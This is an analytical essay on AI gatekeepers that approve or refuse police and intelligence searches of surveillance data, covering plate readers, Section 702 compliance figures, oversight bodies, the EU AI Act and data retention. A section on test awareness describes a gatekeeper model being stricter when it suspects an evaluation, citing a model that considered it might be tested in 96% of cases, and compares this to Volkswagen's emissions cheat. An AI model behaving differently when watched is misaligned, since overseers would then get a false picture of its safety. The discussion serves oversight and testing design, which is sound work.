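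Suppose a police chief tells a gatekeeper to list every car parked outside a union meeting, although there is no case. A law-following gatekeeper would refuse, cite the rule against it and record the attempt. It shouldn't pretend to comply by returning an empty list, because if it did so even once, detectives could no longer rely on a "no match" answer.

Such an AI wouldn't have resolved Anthropic's dispute, because Anthropic objected to some uses it believed were legal. If an agency may lawfully buy a million people's location histories and analyse them, an AI that follows the law will help it do so. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) makes the related point that laws written for people may not be adequate for actions that are harmless when a person does them but harmful at an AI's speed and scale. Police officers routinely follow a single car, but software could follow every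 car in the city.

Many laws depend on intent, which is hard to apply to software. If a model runs thirty follow-up searches that no person chose and one of them tracks an American, it is unclear who, if anyone, "intentionally" used the system for surveillance.

One objection to an AI gatekeeper is that somebody has to decide what is lawful. Courts disagree about Section 702 searches, and El Cajon and California's Attorney General disagree about sharing license plate data. A model that picks a side in these disputes takes over a judge's job, while one that always accepts the agency's legal advice will refuse only what the agency's lawyers already forbid.

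The gatekeeper can be useful without resolving every dispute, because some violations are plain. It can refuse a search under an expired warrant, or one that a court with authority over the agency has prohibited. When the law is unsettled and there is no emergency, it can hold the request and send it to a court or to a lawyer outside the unit that wants the data. It will still wrongly refuse some requests, and an agency may complain with good reason that the gatekeeper's caution has delayed its work.

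OpenAI has set a stricter limit for its own products. In July, *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) introduced principles that also apply to the company's defence work. They rule out "automated determinations that a person meets the legal standard for surveillance". A gatekeeper that approved searches by itself would probably violate this. One that checked searches against a judge's warrant and refused any that fell outside it might not, because a person would already have made the legal decision.

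The other main objection is that a private company shouldn't have a veto over an elected government. MeriTalk quotes acting Attorney General Todd Blanche as insisting that operational control belongs to the government, "not a tech company". OpenAI partly agrees. Its *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) says that the company does not and should not oversee the government, and that decisions about lawfulness belong to authorised public bodies.

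The objection is weak against a company that merely declines to sell. The California court noted that the department is free to choose its AI supplier, and the department did find others. A refusal comes closer to a veto if only one or two companies make a model good enough for the task, or if a company can stop its software in the middle of an operation. That power could block an unlawful search for protesters or a lawful one for a kidnapped child. Voters can't remove the executives who decide, or stop them from dropping the limits if a contract becomes valuable enough.

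Limits set by a developer are therefore best used as a stopgap where the law doesn't set any, which is largely the case for purchased data. The legislature should set the gatekeeper's rule, and the courts should interpret it. The agency and a court should hold the keys, and the developer should hold none. A government that found the rule too strict would then have to ask the legislature to change it, because replacing the supplier would leave the rule in place.

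## Outside oversight and independent testing

To find out how many improper searches a deployed gatekeeper lets through, an outsider has to test the system in daily use. Remote attestation and the existing benchmarks cannot show that number.

### Testing a gatekeeper in daily use

Reading a random sample of decisions is the obvious method, and it works for wrongful refusals but can easily miss wrongful releases, which are much rarer. Take again the gatekeeper that receives a million requests and makes 500 wrongful releases and 19,800 wrongful refusals. An inspector who read 300 of its 29,300 refusals would find about 200 wrong ones, enough to estimate the error rate. Only about one release in 1,900 is wrongful, so an inspector who read 1,000 releases would more likely than not find none. Inspectors still need to sample refusals, because a department could otherwise get a perfect record by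 refusing every doubtful request.

Planted requests let an inspector measure wrongful releases, because the inspector already knows the right answer. An officer working for the inspector might enter a real burglary case number and the plate of the inspector's own car, so that a wrongful release exposes nobody else. If the gatekeeper releases data for 15 of 300 such requests, the measured rate of wrongful release is 5%, and the true rate is probably between 3% and 8%. If it releases data for none of the 300, the true rate could still be about 1%.

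These figures apply only to the kinds of misuse the inspector thought to imitate. A jealous officer's search for a witness in his own case is much harder to detect than a request with "LMAO" as the reason. The inspector can copy the methods of officers who were caught, but not methods that nobody has discovered. Some of the planted requests should also be proper and urgent, such as a search for a missing child, to measure how long the gatekeeper would delay them.

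Before a gatekeeper takes over from human reviewers, it can run in parallel with them. The reviewers make the real decisions, and the gatekeeper records what it would have done. Suppose that out of 10,000 requests, the reviewers refuse 150, the gatekeeper refuses 320, and 90 of those refusals are for the same requests. Their decisions then differ on 290 requests, and a panel of lawyers can settle those without knowing who decided what. The panel should also check a random sample of the 9,620 requests that both approved, because both may have missed the same improper ones. If the panel checks 300 and finds three improper requests, there are probably around 96 among the 9,620.

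A change to the model, its instructions or the records it reads can alter its decisions, so the inspector should repeat the tests after each update. The planted requests should be new each time, since the vendor may have tuned the software to the old ones. With 300 planted requests, the inspector would more likely than not notice a rise in wrongful releases from 5% to 10%, but a rise to 6% would look like chance variation.

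The agency should then publish both error rates and the number of tests each is based on. It should also publish the number of overrides, because neither rate includes searches that bypass the gatekeeper.

### When the model suspects a test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves safely.

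A gatekeeper model may be stricter when it suspects a test, in which case planted requests will make it look safer than it is. Suppose it recognises 80% of the planted requests and refuses them all, but wrongly releases data for 10% of the rest and for 10% of real improper requests. The inspector would measure a wrongful release rate of 2% when the true rate is 10%.

The best planted request is a real one with a single fact changed, because a new account, a case file with only two documents or an unusually neat explanation could give the test away. The inspector can check for such clues by mixing planted and real requests and having the gatekeeper's own model sort them. If the model is right about half the time, it probably can't tell them apart, unless it is sorting them wrongly on purpose. If it is right 90% of the time, the inspector needs better requests.

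Somebody could program a policy engine to behave well during tests, even though the engine itself can't suspect that it is being tested. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars, whose software fully controlled emissions only when it detected an official test. Inspectors have a good chance of finding such a trick if they can read the engine's code and verify which version is running, but they can't read a language model's weights in the same way.

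### What the FBI's figures measure

The FBI's searches of Section 702 data are the best-documented example of what outside oversight can and can't establish. People approve these searches, but an agency that used an AI gatekeeper would probably publish the same two figures, the number of searches and the compliance rate.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) puts the FBI's queries about Americans at 57,094 in 2023 and 7,413 in 2025, a fall of 87%. The count dropped to 5,518 in 2024, then rose by about a third in 2025, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence describes as a slight increase.

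Other published counts seem to conflict with these. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) gives 5,518 for December 2024 and 7,413 for November 2025. These are annual totals, though they read like monthly ones. According to The Record, the second covers December 2024 to November 2025. The Justice Department's inspector general counted 9,089 queries between 20 April 2024 and 20 April 2025, but that figure includes repeats, while the annual totals count each search term once.

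Fewer queries don't necessarily mean fewer improper ones. The Justice Department told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that the paperwork, frequent audits and fear of discipline may be discouraging agents from running proper searches. It also had anecdotal evidence that some staff were reading through the data by hand instead of searching it. An agent who does that may read more of Americans' messages than a search would have returned, even though the number of queries goes down.

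The compliance rates differ because they cover different periods and different rules. The 98.5% comes from the oversight board's report. The next two come from the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), and the last from an official fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026).

| Rate | Queries about Americans | What they complied with |
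|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | April to November 2024 | All the FBI's querying rules |
| 98.6% | April 2024 to April 2025 | All the FBI's querying rules |
| 99.3% | April 2024 to April 2025 | Only the legal standard on purpose, facts and breadth |
| 98.9% | Since the reforms of April 2024 | All the rules, apparently |

FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that, according to the FISA Court, queries were "over 99 percent compliant," Homeland Security Newswire reports. The court cited a rate of 99.1% in March 2025, but that rate measured compliance with the legal standard alone and came from a sample of 17 field divisions. It leaves out searches that met the standard but lacked an attorney's approval.

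The details behind the 98.6% compliance rate are the best evidence that the FBI has improved. Of the 9,089 queries, 127 broke a rule. In 37 cases the agent mistyped the search term, and in 13 the agent searched more widely than planned or approved. Only 18 queries, or 0.2% of the total, lacked enough facts to justify them. In 2021, 9.4% of the queries that the Justice Department reviewed failed the legal standard. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* concludes that the oversight board's report leaves "little doubt" that the administration is carrying out the 2024 reforms in good faith.

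But these rates all depend on the same records. Each week the FBI sends its query logs to the Justice Department's lawyers, who have no independent access to the FBI's systems. The department's inspector general relied on those lawyers' findings instead of evaluating individual queries, and the oversight board took its full-year figures from the inspector general. The American Prospect also notes that the evidence for the FBI's improvement comes from the FBI, the Justice Department and the intelligence director. Three official reports with similar numbers are therefore much weaker evidence than three separate audits would be.

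### Searches the rates leave out

The Justice Department reviews every query that FBI staff have labelled as being about an American, but only samples those labelled as not being about one. Among roughly 11,000 queries with the second label, it found 66 (0.6%) that were about Americans and had therefore escaped the full review. Most of the 66 were honest mistakes, and one person using outdated guidance made 37 of them. But in a separate case, before the FBI began requiring justifications in advance, an employee mislabelled a query to see the results without writing a justification.

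The rates also omit anything the system didn't record as a query, such as an agent's selections in the old participants filter. The FBI turned that filter off in February 2025, ten months into the year the inspector general studied. If agents had used it to open Americans' messages 1,000 times in those months, each use would have been a query without the required approval, and the compliance rate for the year would have been about 89%. The real number of uses could be much lower or higher.

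The rates also don't count proper searches that an attorney turned down or that an agent was too nervous to attempt. If the attorneys became much stricter, the compliance rate would probably go up, even if the FBI missed a threat as a result.

The FBI's own auditing office also reviews the labelled queries, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found it "perpetually" understaffed. The unit responsible had three employees and three contract auditors, and more than a dozen positions were vacant. The auditors' contract was due to end in 2026. In March 2025 the FBI told staff that the office would become part of another division, and its head resigned the following month. The oversight board found that a team of seven auditors was doing the same work after the move. The inspector general had only a year of data and could not conclude that the FBI's problems were "entirely in the past".

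The Justice Department's review is therefore the more important of the two. But the 2024 law that required it set the requirement to expire no later than 20 April 2026. The inspector general urged the department to continue the review.

Outsiders have had trouble seeing even the internal audits. During a lawsuit brought by the Cato Institute, the FBI (2026) released some of its audit records to the institute but redacted passages and withheld some pages entirely.

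### The ruling of March 2026

In its ruling of 17 March 2026 on filter tools, the FISA Court found a problem that the compliance rates had not shown. *Section 702 By the Numbers*, which reported a compliance rate of 98.9%, came out eight days later. According to IBTimes UK, WIRED found that none of the seven fact sheets the government issued that month mentioned the court's findings.

Federal law gave the attorney general and the intelligence director 180 days, until 13 September, to declassify the ruling or publish an unclassified summary of its legal conclusions. The two parties' leaders on the Senate Intelligence Committee had asked for publication by 15 May. In July, Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, told senators in writing that he expected to release it before the deadline. The government published nothing. The year before, it had met the deadline, releasing the ruling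 of 18 March 2025 after 178 days.

On 26 October, Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff wrote to Blanche and the intelligence director, Jay Clayton. They accused the administration of illegally hiding an opinion that documents "serious abuses", and demanded that it release the opinion and name the officials responsible by 6 November. EPIC also requested the opinion in October, and sued on 24 November after ODNI failed to respond.

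There may be good reasons to redact parts of the ruling, since describing the filters could reveal how agencies search. But the government could still publish a summary of the legal conclusions, which the law accepts as an alternative. Without a summary, outsiders can't tell how many searches worried the court or whether the agencies have fixed the tools.

Congress is deciding whether to renew Section 702. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* says that the government has given Congress its last four semiannual compliance reports but has not declassified them. In April the House passed a bill that would have ODNI review every FBI search for an American's information each month, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up.

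The expiry date has worked poorly as a way for Congress to make agencies answer questions about a power they want to keep. The lapse in June didn't stop collection, which the court's approval allows until 17 March 2027. Communications companies that refuse to hand over data still risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). In November Clayton testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center argues that collection could continue even after March, because an application for new approvals would extend the current ones until the court rules.

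Publication of a gatekeeper's error rates shouldn't depend on the agency under review. A law could require the inspector to publish the rates directly on a fixed date, and could suspend the gatekeeper's power to approve searches by itself if the rates don't appear. People would then have to approve each search, which would give the agency a reason to meet the deadline.

### Which institutions could do the testing

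Several existing bodies have some of the powers an inspector would need. In the Netherlands, one body approves the intelligence services' use of intrusive powers in advance, and another, the CTIVD, reviews what the services do.

| Body | Power to stop something | Access and technical skill |
|---|---|---|
| FISA Court | Can reject procedures or order changes | Relies mostly on what the government reports, but can appoint technical experts |
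| Justice Department inspector general | None; makes recommendations | Can obtain documents and question staff |
| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | None; gives advice | Sees classified material, but has one member out of five |
| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Senior judges in the office must approve most warrants | Has inspectors and a technology panel that the law requires |
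| Dutch approval body (TIB) | Its refusals are binding | A small panel, mostly former judges |
| Dutch review body (CTIVD) | Can halt some operations, under a law in force since July 2024 | Can get direct access to the services' data |

A watchdog can weaken quickly. The US oversight board needs three members to conduct official business but has only one, so its staff published the April report under a special policy, without a board vote. Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) notes that the report emphasised the danger of too few searches, although the board has historically focused on misuse.

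An oversight body with strong powers can also miss a failure inside a computer system. In 2019 it emerged that MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, had for years failed to apply the legal limits on keeping data obtained under warrants. The UK Commissioner's judges had approved warrants assuming that MI5 was following the rules, and the Commissioner learned of the problem from MI5 itself.

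Some of these bodies have examined automated systems. The FISA Court has ruled on the filters and on the NSA's and CIA's processing tools. In 2022, the CTIVD published a review of the software that Dutch services use to search open sources automatically.

The US inspector general saw the FBI's Query Assistant, the tool that most resembles an AI gatekeeper, which was due to launch in August 2025. An agent enters the purpose, justification and design of a proposed search, and the tool rates the risk that the search would break the rules as low, medium or high and gives reasons. It can also compare the search with earlier ones that broke the rules. The tool is only advisory, and the FBI had not decided how its staff would use it.

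The DOJ Office of the Inspector General watched a demonstration but could not question users, because the tool was still in development. One witness doubted the accuracy of the tool's ratings and worried that agents would abandon a proper search after a high-risk rating, which would amount to a wrongful refusal that nobody recorded. The developers were also considering machine learning to help agents write compliant justifications. That would undermine the justifications as a check, because reviewers use them to judge whether the agent understood the rule and had the facts.

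None of these bodies appears to have published error rates for an AI that approves or refuses searches. To measure them, an inspector would need direct access to the gatekeeper, a legal right to submit false requests through ordinary accounts, and a few engineers. A demonstration or a review of logs provided by the agency wouldn't be enough. The CTIVD's access probably comes closest to what the inspector would need, while the FISA Court has more power to act on the results. The inspector could run the tests and report to the court, which could refuse to renew its approval of a gatekeeper that failed.

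### What the EU's AI Act would require

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and a gatekeeper isn't automatically one of them. The uses the Act lists as high-risk include identifying people by their faces in recorded footage, profiling people during a criminal investigation, evaluating the reliability of evidence, and helping a judge apply the law to facts. A gatekeeper that searches stored video for a face would normally be high-risk. One that only checks a license plate and two dates against a warrant probably would not, even though it decides whether police see someone's movements.

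The list also includes systems that monitor and evaluate employees' behaviour. Software that checks officers' searches for misuse could therefore be classified as high-risk because of its effect on the officers, while the gatekeeper that protects the drivers is not classified that way.

The developer of a high-risk gatekeeper would have to assess and reduce the risks, document the design, build in automatic logs and make human oversight possible. It would also have to test the system's accuracy and state the results in the instructions it gives the police. Before first using the system, the police would have to assess its effect on fundamental rights. They would also have to assign trained people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep the logs for at least six months. Serious incidents would have to be reported to the regulator.

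The Act's requirements fall short of the field tests described above. The developer gives its accuracy figures to the police, but the Act doesn't require it to publish the rates of wrongful release and wrongful refusal. Police systems are listed in a part of the EU's register that the public can't read. For most uses on the list, the developer assesses its own compliance. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, but a routine model update might not count as one.

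Under one provision, a public body that protects fundamental rights can ask the regulator to organise a technical test of a high-risk system if it can't tell from the documents whether the system has complied with the law. A data protection authority could use that provision to request a test with planted searches.

Like the rule on outside authorisation, these duties start in December 2027, but public authorities have until August 2030 for their existing systems. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It would therefore cover a gatekeeper that a police force shared with an intelligence service, but not one that guarded only the intelligence service's intercepted messages.

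## Does a reliable gatekeeper justify keeping the data?

Suppose the gatekeeper works. It applies the access rules almost without error, nobody can get around it, and outsiders can verify both. A police chief might then argue that the city should store more data and keep it longer:

1. Surveillance does harm when somebody misuses the data.
2. The gatekeeper prevents most misuse.
3. Stored data helps police prevent and solve serious crimes.
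4. So the city may store the data, provided it stays behind the gatekeeper.

If we assume the gatekeeper is reliable, we also assume that the data won't be misused. The argument for keeping the data then depends on whether misuse is the only serious harm, and on how much crime the data prevents or solves.

### The case for watching more

The philosopher Bostrom (2019) makes the most ambitious case for surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He imagines that somebody discovers an easy way to cause mass destruction, such as a nuclear weapon made from glass, metal and batteries. If even one person in a million would use it whatever the punishment, police would have to stop each of them beforehand, which would require watching everyone.

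In Bostrom's illustration, everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings and passes suspicious activity to an officer. It blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them, while other software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. At about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world GDP. A crisis might leave only a few days to act, too few to build the system, so he considers building it early and leaving it mostly unused. To limit abuse, several independent parties would have to agree before it could operate, and each official would see only what they needed.

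Bostrom gives no overall verdict and raises several of the objections himself. His argument supports storing plate data less than it seems to. A gatekeeper that waits for a warrant won't stop a bomb-maker whom nobody suspects. To find that person, software would have to assess everyone's behaviour without waiting for a request, and it would often be wrong. If it raised one false alarm per American every ten years, officers would have about 93,000 to check every day. Someone who thinks such a weapon is likely may accept that, but the threat is a reason for constant monitoring and has little bearing on whether to keep last month's plate records.

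The researcher Garfinkel made a more modest case in a 2018 talk, arguing that automation can weaken the trade-off people usually assume between security and privacy. Software can examine data in place of staff who might use their access to look up former partners. NSA staff did this often enough to have a name for it, "LoveInt". An agency can also measure a program's error rate, while nobody knows how often a particular officer's suspicions are right.

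However, one of Garfinkel's examples is an argument against storing more data. Suppose the same unknown person robs three banks. Police would traditionally collect the records of every phone near each bank, tens of thousands in all, and look for a phone that was near all three. A cryptographic method published in 2014 compares the three lists while they stay encrypted and reveals only the phones on all of them, perhaps one or two. The police can get their lead without the government holding its own copy of the records, though the phone companies still store them, which remains a risk.

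### What stored data has solved

Langley says Flock's technology helps police solve more than one million crimes a year, and that in July 2026 it detected over 1,000 missing people and over 20,000 stolen cars. The benefit would be substantial even if only a small fraction of these cases depended on the cameras.

Flock's figure of one million is hard to interpret. Going by FBI statistics, US police clear roughly one and a half million violent and property crimes a year, so Flock would have helped with most of them unless its count includes many lesser offences. "Assists" could also include cases where a detective ran a search but a witness had already solved the crime.

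The figures for July probably depend heavily on live alerts. A camera can compare each passing plate with a list of stolen cars and missing people, then discard the plates that don't match. Storage also lets police look up where a car was before anyone knew it mattered. A live alert would have been useless on the night of the Fresno hit-and-run because police weren't yet looking for a grey pickup. To judge the case for storage, a city needs to know how many serious crimes its detectives solved with sightings that were a day, a week or a month old, and would not have solved without them. Langley's totals don't list those cases separately.

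Supporters of Section 702 make similarly strong claims. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that a lapse would be "devastating to our national security", and Senator Chuck Grassley cited the plot against Taylor Swift's concerts in Vienna. Homeland Security Newswire's opinion piece *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026) replies that a genuinely urgent target can justify an individual court order under the parts of the law that haven't expired. That works for a suspect the agencies already know about, but it is less convincing for one they first discover through somebody else's stored messages.

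### People who behave as if someone is looking

People may avoid a mosque, a clinic or a protest because a camera records who goes there, even if no officer ever looks at the footage. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. Recording alone can cause it, so it could persist even if a gatekeeper prevented all misuse.

The best evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet and phone data the NSA was collecting. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney examined monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban. Views had been rising before the revelations, then fell by roughly 20 to 30%, depending on the method of comparison, and the upward trend didn't resume. Articles on less sensitive subjects showed no comparable drop. The Boston Marathon bombing that April may explain some of the fall, because it had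 probably drawn extra readers to the same articles.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller effect in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*. They used Google's published data to track 282 search terms in 11 countries and had people rate each term's sensitivity. In the United States, searches for terms that raters thought might get them into trouble with the government fell by about two points on Google's 100-point scale.

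These studies are about reading and searching online, and people may care less about a record of where they drive. They also can't show how a gatekeeper would change the result. The NSA's programmes had access rules, and President Obama assured the public that June that nobody was listening to their phone calls. People changed their behaviour anyway, but they had just learned of the programmes from a leak and had little reason to trust the assurance. Rules that outsiders could verify might reassure people more.

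Before expanding its cameras, a city could test whether a gatekeeper would make residents less likely to avoid places where they might be recorded. It could describe only the cameras to 2,000 randomly chosen residents, and both the cameras and the gatekeeper to another 2,000, then ask both groups whether they would attend a protest or visit an addiction clinic. If the answers were the same, the gatekeeper would have done nothing to reduce this avoidance. The city should report results separately for people who have had bad experiences with the police, since they have the most reason to stay away and are probably the hardest to reassure.

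### Living under a power that could look

Philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the US Republican Party) define freedom as the absence of domination, which means being at another person's mercy. Their standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave can do as he likes, but only because his master permits it, so he isn't free.

Roberts (2015), in *A republican account of the value of privacy*, applies this to people who lose their privacy. His account covers three cases: someone uses the information to interfere in the person's life, the person knows about the loss but nobody interferes, or the person never finds out and nothing happens to them. If only misuse counts, it is hard to explain what is wrong in the third case. Roberts argues that the loss can still matter because it may give someone else the power to interfere.

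A gatekeeper does better against this objection than an audit does. An audit discourages the Georgia police chief from looking up his former girlfriend, but he can still do it. A gatekeeper he can't bypass takes away that ability, so she no longer depends on his self-restraint.

She still depends on whoever sets the gatekeeper's rules. Supporters can reply that this objection would apply to every state, because every state has powers it could abuse. Police, for example, could break down anyone's door tomorrow. Republicans answer that a power doesn't dominate people if they effectively control how it is used. Being open about surveillance doesn't give them that control. If a city publishes its rules but gives residents no say in them, residents are still at its mercy.

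*Surveillance, freedom and the republic* argues that surveillance has outgrown the institutions republicans traditionally rely on to control power. It proposes a dedicated "surveillance antipower" and stronger protection of privacy. A gatekeeper that can't open the data without a court's key might count as a small antipower. The objection therefore doesn't rule out keeping the data, but whether keeping it is justified depends on who controls the gatekeeper as well as on how accurate it is.

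### Leaks and later governments

In 2019 US Customs and Border Protection disclosed that hackers had stolen photographs of travellers and licence plates. It said the theft affected fewer than 100,000 people. A subcontractor had copied the images to its own network, against the agency's rules. Good access controls on the agency's system would not have stopped the hackers, because they took the images from the subcontractor's network.

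Supporters can answer that encrypting the images at the camera would have made the copies useless. This is a good answer for copies of the store, but encryption doesn't protect data that the gatekeeper has properly released into case files, or stop a thief who breaks into the gatekeeper itself. The damage from such a break-in depends on how much data is kept. A thief who could read everything Flock's cameras record would get around 20 billion sightings if every agency kept them for 30 days, and fewer than 5 billion if they kept them for seven.

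A change of government is harder to defend against, because the new rule may be legal. The US Census Bureau used to promise that nobody would use people's answers against them, but in 1942 Congress suspended that protection for the war. The bureau supplied figures on where Japanese Americans lived, which helped the government round them up. The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson found that in 1943 it also gave the Treasury names and addresses in the Washington area. A gatekeeper that applied the law in force would have released those names and addresses too.

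Split keys and published rules can help against an operator who quietly edits the access rules, but not once a legislature has changed the law and the courts apply it. A hostile government could also build its own surveillance system, as supporters point out, but that system could only record people from then on. A government that inherits five years of sightings can find out who attended a meeting when attending was still safe.

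### Would a trusted gatekeeper lead to more collection?

Officials may find it easier to justify new cameras if they can promise that a gatekeeper will control access to the footage. Bostrom describes a similar drift, in which a society keeps collecting a little more data because each step is convenient, and ends up with something close to full surveillance.

This objection is weak as far as misuse is concerned. If the gatekeeper stops 95% of improper searches, officers would have to attempt twenty times as many to get the same number through as they would without it. But the other harms increase with the amount of data, and the gatekeeper does much less to reduce them. A city that doubled its storage because misuse had become rare would expose twice as much data to a thief or a later government.

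The strength of the effect is hard to estimate, because governments expand their systems without any such reassurance. According to EPIC (2026), the FBI is preparing to spend $36 million on a nationwide plate reader system that can track any vehicle in "near real time". A legislature could guard against the drift by voting on the gatekeeper separately from the number of cameras and the storage period.

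### Deleting the data early

Deletion protects against thieves, later governments and undiscovered flaws in the gatekeeper. Flock cut its default storage period for license plate data from 30 days to seven in August 2026 to match its recommendation. The ACLU, which recommends 48 hours, calls the change a possible step in the right direction.

The new default will take a long time to have much effect. It applies only to new police customers, as Flock Safety (2026) told its private clients in September. The thousands of agencies that already use the system keep their current retention periods unless they choose to change them. The City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?* page, for example, lists a period of 30 days.

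Langley justifies keeping data for seven days with an analysis showing that over 90% of searches without a full plate happen within a week. The ACLU quotes Flock as saying that roughly 90% of *all* searches do. The difference matters because a detective who has the full plate is already looking for a particular car and may want its history. Both figures measure searches rather than solved crimes, so the late searches could include many of the murders in which a suspect emerges only after three weeks. The figures could also understate the demand for older data, since nobody can search sightings that the system has already deleted.

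Flock is adding an "Evidence Mode" for slow cases and has described it in two ways. Langley says detectives will use it to preserve specific data for an active investigation. In a statement quoted by the ACLU, the company says data is preserved "when a search is tied to a case number". If that is accurate, nearly every search will preserve something once case codes become compulsory. The ACLU warns that if the mode kept all the data a search covers, not just the matches, it could retain everything Flock collects indefinitely. Many searches cover more than a thousand camera networks at once, so this would be worse than the old 30-day retention period.

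A gatekeeper could prevent that. In the Fresno case, it would preserve the pickup's sightings on the two approved nights, delete the rest on schedule and require a supervisor to renew the exception every few months. It could also keep the sealed copy that a defence lawyer may need and that a simple seven-day rule would destroy.

### Requiring a warrant

The U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* would keep the store of Section 702 data and renew the programme until April 2030. Officials could run a search about an American or anyone in the United States, but couldn't open the messages it found without a court order or warrant covering that person. The exceptions are consent, some defensive cybersecurity work, and emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. An official who used the emergency exception would have to explain it to the FISA Court and Congress within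 14 days.

This suits a gatekeeper unusually well, because software can run the search and keep the results sealed until the order arrives. The bill would also settle some of the disputes over what counts as a query. Its definition includes automated searches and searches within the results of an earlier one, which is what the FBI's participants filter does. A search would count as one about an American if finding information about Americans was a significant purpose, even if nobody typed a name. When software searches by itself, the agency would have to attribute the search to the employee who caused it. Agencies would have to delete most information about Americans within five years, but a new government could still inherit a lot of it.

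The FBI argues that a warrant requirement would amount to a ban, since many applications would fail the legal standard and others would take too long. It ran about 20 queries a day about Americans in 2025, while the FISA Court issues only a few hundred individual orders a year. But the bill requires an order only to open results, so a search that found nothing wouldn't need one. If many of the remaining applications failed, that could mean the standard is too strict for early leads, or that agents have been reading messages without good reason. The Foundation for American Innovation accepts that some investigations would slow slightly and points out that the Fourth Amendment already slows house searches and wiretaps in the same way.

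In January 2025 a federal judge became the first to rule that warrantless searches of this data for information about Americans violate the Fourth Amendment, and the government appealed. Congress remains divided. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner want to renew the programme before the new Congress meets, while Senator Ron Wyden opposes doing so without major reforms. According to Banner and Backbone, Himes has warned officials that a renewal early next year would be "a very different 702".

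A narrower bill on plate readers would require federal agencies to get a warrant before searching data from state and local systems, according to *Congressman Keith Self Introduces the PRIVACY Act* (2026), from Rep. Keith Self's office. A gatekeeper could enforce that requirement with one field for the receiving agency and another for the warrant. Local police could keep storing and searching the data as they do now.

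The U.S. House of Representatives' *Surveillance Accountability Act* (2026) goes much further. It would forbid the government to collect, keep, search or analyse plate reader data without a warrant or the driver's informed consent. The office of Rep. Boebert, one of the bill's two sponsors, describes this as restricting "persistent location databases". But no judge can issue a warrant for every car before it passes a camera, so the bill would seem to end ordinary plate reading wherever it applies. It isn't clear from the wording whether it would bind city police, who run many of the cameras. The bill's general exception for emergencies, as drafted, doesn't cover plate data. Read literally, the bill would require police looking for a kidnapped child to get a warrant before checking the cameras.

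### Which alternatives work with a gatekeeper

Some of these measures need a gatekeeper to enforce them, and others leave it with little or nothing to guard.

| Alternative | What police lose | Is a gatekeeper still useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban plate readers except for tolls | Live alerts and past sightings | No, except for the toll records |
| Check plates against a wanted list and store nothing else | Past sightings | Only to control who goes on the list |
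| Delete after seven days, with exceptions for cases | Leads that emerge later | Yes, for that week and for the exceptions |
| Require a court order to open results | Time, and searches that fail the standard | Yes, to keep the results sealed |
| Leave records with phone companies and match them encrypted | The freedom to browse | Mostly no, though someone must approve each match |
| Surveillance Accountability Act | Nearly all plate reading | Hardly, for plate data |

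Representatives Scott Perry and Chuy García proposed the ban in the first row in May 2026 as an amendment to a highway bill, and EPIC joined more than 40 other groups in supporting it. For plate readers, it is the only option in the table that deals fully with chilling effects, leaks and later governments. It would also have left police in Aurora without the cameras that found the stolen car with a child inside.

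A city with a reliable gatekeeper has good reason to put its existing data behind it, and a stronger case for keeping recent data that detectives often use. But the gatekeeper is a poor reason to collect more data or store it for years, because it can't prevent most of the harms that grow with the amount of data stored. A city would do better to choose its storage period as if the gatekeeper might one day fail or come under a hostile government's control.

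Flock's new default makes it possible to test how much police benefit from keeping plate data longer. Some cities will keep the data for seven days while similar ones stay at 30. If both groups go on solving about the same share of robberies and murders, the extra 23 days exposed drivers with very little benefit. If the seven-day cities solve a smaller share, supporters of longer storage will have much better evidence than a count of crimes in which the cameras helped.
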